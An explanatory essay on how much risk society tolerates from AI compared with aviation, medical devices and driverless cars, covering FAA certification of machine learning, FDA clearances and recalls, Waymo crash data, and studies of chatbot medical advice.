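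The agent's failure rate of 39% is almost 400 million times the FAA's limit of one in a billion. That ratio has no useful meaning because most of the agent's failures would annoy a customer, whereas the FAA's limit is for failures that could destroy an aircraft.

An engine shutting down in flight is a closer equivalent to a failed task, because the rest of the system should be able to handle it. For twin-engine airliners that fly up to three hours from an airport, the FAA's target is about one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. An agent that failed only 1 task in 100 would still fail 500 times as often per task as an engine shutting down at that rate does per hour. Flying is much safer than the failure rate of a single engine would suggest, because the other engine can usually keep the aircraft in the air. An AI agent's mistakes can likewise be harmless if someone checks its work or it has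 no access to anything important.

To estimate the risk of serious harm, a developer would have to multiply the agent's failure rate by the chance that a failure goes uncorrected and causes that harm. Suppose the agent fails 1 task in 100, people miss a tenth of its failures, and 1 in 10,000 of the missed failures causes serious harm. The risk would then be 1 in 10 million per task. Reliability tests measure the failure rate. The other two numbers depend on where people use the agent, and data on them are scarce.

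Even the same limit would allow very different amounts of harm in the two industries. If the world's airline flights last two and a half hours on average, a failure condition that occurs once in a billion flight hours would happen about once a decade. An AI service that answers a billion requests a day would have a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day.

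## What happens when AI enters fields that already have safety norms?

The same kind of neural network can spot an approaching aircraft in a camera image, mark a suspicious patch on a lung scan, or find a cyclist for a driverless car. These three products face very different rules, so the newness of a technology does not decide how much risk people tolerate. Aviation regulators have kept machine-learning systems out of critical roles, while the FDA has cleared more than a thousand AI medical devices, often with little or no testing on patients. American states have let driverless cars onto public roads under rules that range from a strict permit system to almost nothing.

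### Why learned systems don't fit aviation's software rules

Developers of airliner software must connect every function to a written requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. For example, if a warning must sound when the wheels are still up below 500 feet, an engineer can point to the code that checks the height and the wheels, and to its tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of aviation software certification.

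Developers train a neural network on examples rather than writing its rules. Training produces thousands or more numerical weights, none of which can be singled out as the part that recognises gliders, for example. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that this prevents engineers from tracing requirements through to the design. Listing the ways a system could fail is also hard, because engineers may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance. Developers therefore rely more heavily on tests, which can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

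The FAA expects its general regulations to work for AI, since they just require that a system does its job and fails only in acceptable ways. Its detailed methods for checking software are inadequate for learned systems, so it is developing new ones with companies, project by project. If developers freeze an AI system before flight, each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA treats AI that keeps learning in service as a research topic, because nobody can check every version of it.

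The FAA wants to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft, small drones and functions where a failure would do little damage. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for the industry, have taken a similar approach. Their draft standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), excludes systems that learn in flight and any function whose failure would be worse than "major", the grade that Boeing wrongly gave MCAS. The two bodies started work in 2019 and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE later gave a target of 31 December 2026.

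The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask what a system is for, where it should not be used, how its developers chose the training data, and how it behaves in unusual conditions. They should also ask what the human is supposed to do, because putting a person "in the loop" is not enough if that person can't realistically notice a mistake and take over.

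EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In September 2026, the agency had yet to respond to public comments on the rules, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation.

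### Does AI fly airliners yet?

No machine-learning system appears to perform a flight-critical function in airline service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* (2026) describes airlines using AI to plan routes, predict when parts will need maintenance and look for damage in photographs. People can usually check the results of these uses before they affect a flight.

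The closest thing to an exception may be ACAS X, a newer standard for equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. According to the FAA's roadmap, it uses risk models developed through machine learning. But a computer works out the instructions for pilots in advance from a model of how aircraft move, so ACAS X is very different from a neural network trained on pictures.

A much less critical system has already taken years. PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots of small aircraft about other traffic, including gliders and drones that send out no signal. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that the American manufacturer Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021. Its partner, the Swiss start-up Daedalean, at one point expected approval by early 2025 (Warwick, *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*).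 AIN (2025) later put the expected date at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation, and neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced PilotEye's approval since.

This caution can cause the kind of hidden harm that Huber described, since a pilot may hit a glider that PilotEye would have helped them see. But the delay also reflects a gap in knowledge, because regulators had no accepted way to check such a system when Avidyne applied.

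Engineers may be able to avoid certifying the network itself by using run-time assurance, in which a conventional program monitors the network and takes over if it goes outside safe limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, assesses this method among others. Suppose a network steers a drone, and the monitor turns the drone back whenever it comes within 100 metres of a building. Regulators can then trace the monitor's requirements in the usual way, even if nobody can explain the network. This works only if engineers can define the safe limits and the monitor can act in time. It would be little use for a network that detects something no other instrument can.

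### Medical devices cleared by similarity

Most AI medical devices reach American hospitals through a route that Congress created in 1976, known as 510(k) clearance after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one that is legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. Only the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, generally need full approval backed by clinical evidence.

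For example, a company might sell software that highlights possible fractures on X-rays. If an earlier program does the same thing, the company can compare the two on old X-rays with known diagnoses. It might not have to show how doctors perform when they use the software on new patients.

Resemblance to a predecessor is weaker evidence of safety for a medical device than for an airliner. Airliners have millions of recorded flights behind them, whereas a device's predicate, the earlier device it is compared to, may never have been tested in a clinical trial. The resemblance can also be loose. In 2023, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices were based on a predicate that did not use AI.

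The FDA's list of AI devices has grown quickly. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 950 in November 2024, nearly all cleared for their similarity to existing devices. Gamble (2025), in *Most of AI-Enabled Medical Device Recalls Came From Public Firms, Says JAMA*, gives a total of 1,247. She dates that total to August 2024, which can't be right if there were only 950 devices three months later. It is probably the figure for mid-2025.

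Lee and colleagues matched the 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, about 6%, in 182 recall events. The most common reason, a wrong diagnosis or measurement, accounted for 109 events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared by similarity.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020. They suggest requiring tests on new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the company confirms its device works.

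The result doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because careless companies may both skip validation and write worse software. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, which Lee and colleagues think could reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Those companies may also have had more customers to find faults. Counting recall events is less informative than counting recalled devices, because one fault could produce several events if it affected several products.

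The link between recalls and missing validation also looked weaker in a later analysis of 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices without information on clinical studies had a recall rate about 39% higher than those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study.

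Many recalls are software corrections made before anyone is hurt, and about 92% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study would go five years without a recall. But the early recalls suggest that some companies are finding faults once devices are in use that they could have found beforehand. The FDA applies its existing standard to AI devices, which is much looser than its standard for new drugs.

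### How safe are driverless cars?

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In 2025 its researchers published a study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. The researchers identified the cars' crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government.

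Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer crashes of this type in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common, although some were too rare for a small increase to be detected.

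The employer's interest in the result is a reason for caution, but the crash reports are public, so others can check much of the work. The larger gap is in the evidence about deaths. Americans have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so even human drivers might not kill anyone in 56.7 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. By the same 3/*p* rule, it would need 2.75 billion to show that it was ten times as safe.

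An average can also hide a specific weakness. A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver at junctions and still make a mistake that almost any human would avoid. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

### How much safer do people want them to be?

For a study published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether a given level of traffic risk was acceptable. The level varied between respondents, and some read about driverless cars while others read about cars with human drivers. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to accept them at the same rate. The risk of driverless cars had to be about 100 times lower than the current risk of driving for half the respondents to find it acceptable. The researchers called the lower standard "tolerable" and the higher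 one "broadly acceptable", much as HSE does for nuclear power.

People may have a sensible reason to want driverless cars to be more than slightly safer than the average driver. Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2021 that people ask for very safe driverless cars partly because they think they drive better than average. A car that is twice as safe as the average driver wouldn't make someone safer if they already drive that safely. Some of these people are wrong about their own driving, but many could be right, because drunk and reckless drivers push up the average risk.

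Families for Safe Streets, an American group that campaigns to end traffic deaths, has proposed a standard between those two levels, though much closer to the lower one. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group's policy counsel, Marco Conner, writes that driverless cars should be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average, and never less safe than them in any conditions in which the cars are allowed to operate. The group's long-term goal is for them to be 100 times as safe.

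The second requirement makes a difference. Suppose a car drives 99% of its miles in good weather, where it is 20 times as safe as a human, and 1% in snow, where it is three times as dangerous. Its average risk is about 8% of a human's (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 3), so it passes the ten-times test even though it should not be driving in snow.

Conner also wants companies to get a regulator's permission at each stage, from simulation to full release, and to compensate victims up to a set amount without a dispute over fault. He credits government regulation with making flying up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, but airliners also have professional crews and rarely meet pedestrians. He cites Waymo's claim that its cars are eight to 12 times as safe as human drivers, and says it needs independent checking. If the claim is right, the proposed average may be achievable for injuries,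 but showing it for deaths would still take billions of miles.

### Releasing early and the risk of a backlash

A strict standard could lead to more deaths if it keeps safer cars off the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they tried, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

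An invented example shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose crashes kill 40,000 people a year when humans do all the driving, and driverless cars will eventually do 90% of the driving and be 90% safer. They will then save 32,400 lives a year. If waiting for better cars delays this by five years, 162,000 more people will die in the long run. Most of the benefit comes from reaching the later, much safer stage sooner, and only a small part comes from the slightly safer early cars.

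The result therefore depends on whether early release makes that stage arrive sooner. It does if cars improve mainly by driving among the public and if customers need years to switch. If companies could improve the cars just as quickly on test tracks and in simulators, waiting would lose much less. Economists who model AI also disagree about whether learning comes from use or from laboratory work.

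The RAND model also leaves out the possibility that early crashes turn the public against driverless cars. Suppose early release has a chance *q* of causing a backlash that delays the technology by 15 years. The expected delay is then 15*q* years, so early release beats a guaranteed five-year wait only if *q* is below one in three. A company that releases cars carelessly could cause more deaths through the backlash than through its own crashes.

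The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car shows how careless a company could be. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and made no provision for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and made its own system wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but she had been watching a video on her phone.

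Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and it had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Most of these weaknesses were visible on paper, so a regulator who asked to see a safety case would probably have found them before the crash, but Arizona had not asked for one. The NTSB, which couldn't order a safety assessment itself, recommended that the federal government require one before such tests.

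Uber suspended its tests for nine months and sold the division in 2020. California, which requires permits, had more control over Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a woman, whom another vehicle had already hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next year. The industry survived both cases, so a backlash against one company does not necessarily spread to others.

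### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can kill. A laboratory may produce a better model every few months, but hospitals and airlines take years to test it, change how they work and satisfy regulators. On this view, people mostly use chatbots for tasks where mistakes do little harm, while an AI system built to fly an airliner has to meet aviation's rules. It is therefore misleading to ask why society accepts risks from chatbots that it would forbid in airliners.

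In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) make a similar point from within aviation, noting that entertainment and retail adopted AI widely because failures there are not catastrophic.

Four uses of AI give the argument mixed support:

| Use of AI | Who must approve it first in the United States? | How far it had spread by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-critical systems on airliners | FAA | Apparently none in service |
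| Medical devices | FDA, usually by similarity to an earlier device | More than 1,200 cleared |
| Driverless cars | Depends on the state | Taxi services in several cities |
| General chatbots that people ask about their health | Nobody | Hundreds of millions of users |

Aircraft strongly support the argument that existing safety norms govern AI and that AI spreads slowly. Medical devices support only the first claim, because the norm for devices was already permissive. The fast clearance of medical AI may be less alarming than it looks, since much of this software assists doctors instead of replacing them. The American Medical Association advises against using AI without oversight by a health professional, Healthcare Brew reports.

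Driverless cars spread slowly. Google began work on them in 2009, and Waymo first offered the general public rides without a driver in 2020. The technology was hard to get right, and some companies were careful. Existing norms were not the main reason, because Arizona, where Waymo launched the service, had hardly any. Uber's lack of care led to the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by one of its test cars in Arizona in 2018.

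One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is also awkward for them. They describe a program from Epic, a medical records company, that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's tests, but in 2021 outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital system and raised many false alarms. The example shows why hospitals should be slow to trust such tools, but hundreds of them were already using this one, which had never needed FDA clearance.

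### Medical advice from chatbots

The hardest case for the objection is a general chatbot that people ask about their health. Under American law, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a program for diagnosing chest pain, but generally not to sell one for answering questions of every kind, even if many users ask it about chest pain and a wrong answer is just as dangerous to a patient.

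When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the new product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT had been public for just over three years, so this use spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would lead one to expect for something that can lead to deaths.

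An AI model's good test scores do not show that its medical advice helps people. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether such advice helps in a study of 1,298 people in Britain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and tried to name the condition and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

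On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the models did so in less than 35%, and they were no better than the control group at either task. Participants often left out important details, and the models sometimes mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But a company that tested only the model would have badly overestimated how useful it was to patients. Medical devices that haven't been tested in a clinic raise the same concern.

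Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch, using 60 written cases. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. Written cases leave out the follow-up questions that a real conversation might include, so the rate in practice could differ.

Chatbots can also help. In a 2025 study of almost 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Kenya, staff with access to an AI assistant made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors than staff without it. OpenAI ran the study with the clinics. Trained staff made the decisions, so the study is weak evidence about people using a chatbot alone at home. But someone who can't afford a doctor may otherwise have only a search engine or no advice. A rule that kept chatbots from discussing health until they had passed a trial could therefore do harm as well as good.

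Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot only gives advice. The user still decides what to do, and a pharmacist still won't supply a prescription drug without a prescription. That protects people from some bad advice, such as a suggestion to take a dangerous drug, but not from advice to stay at home during a heart attack.

Serious harm from a chatbot's medical advice could also go unnoticed. If bad advice seriously harmed one user in a million each week, 230 million weekly users would mean about 12,000 people harmed a year. A drug company has to pass reports of serious harm to the FDA, but the maker of a general chatbot has no similar duty for medical advice, and a doctor treating the patient might never learn that a chatbot was involved.
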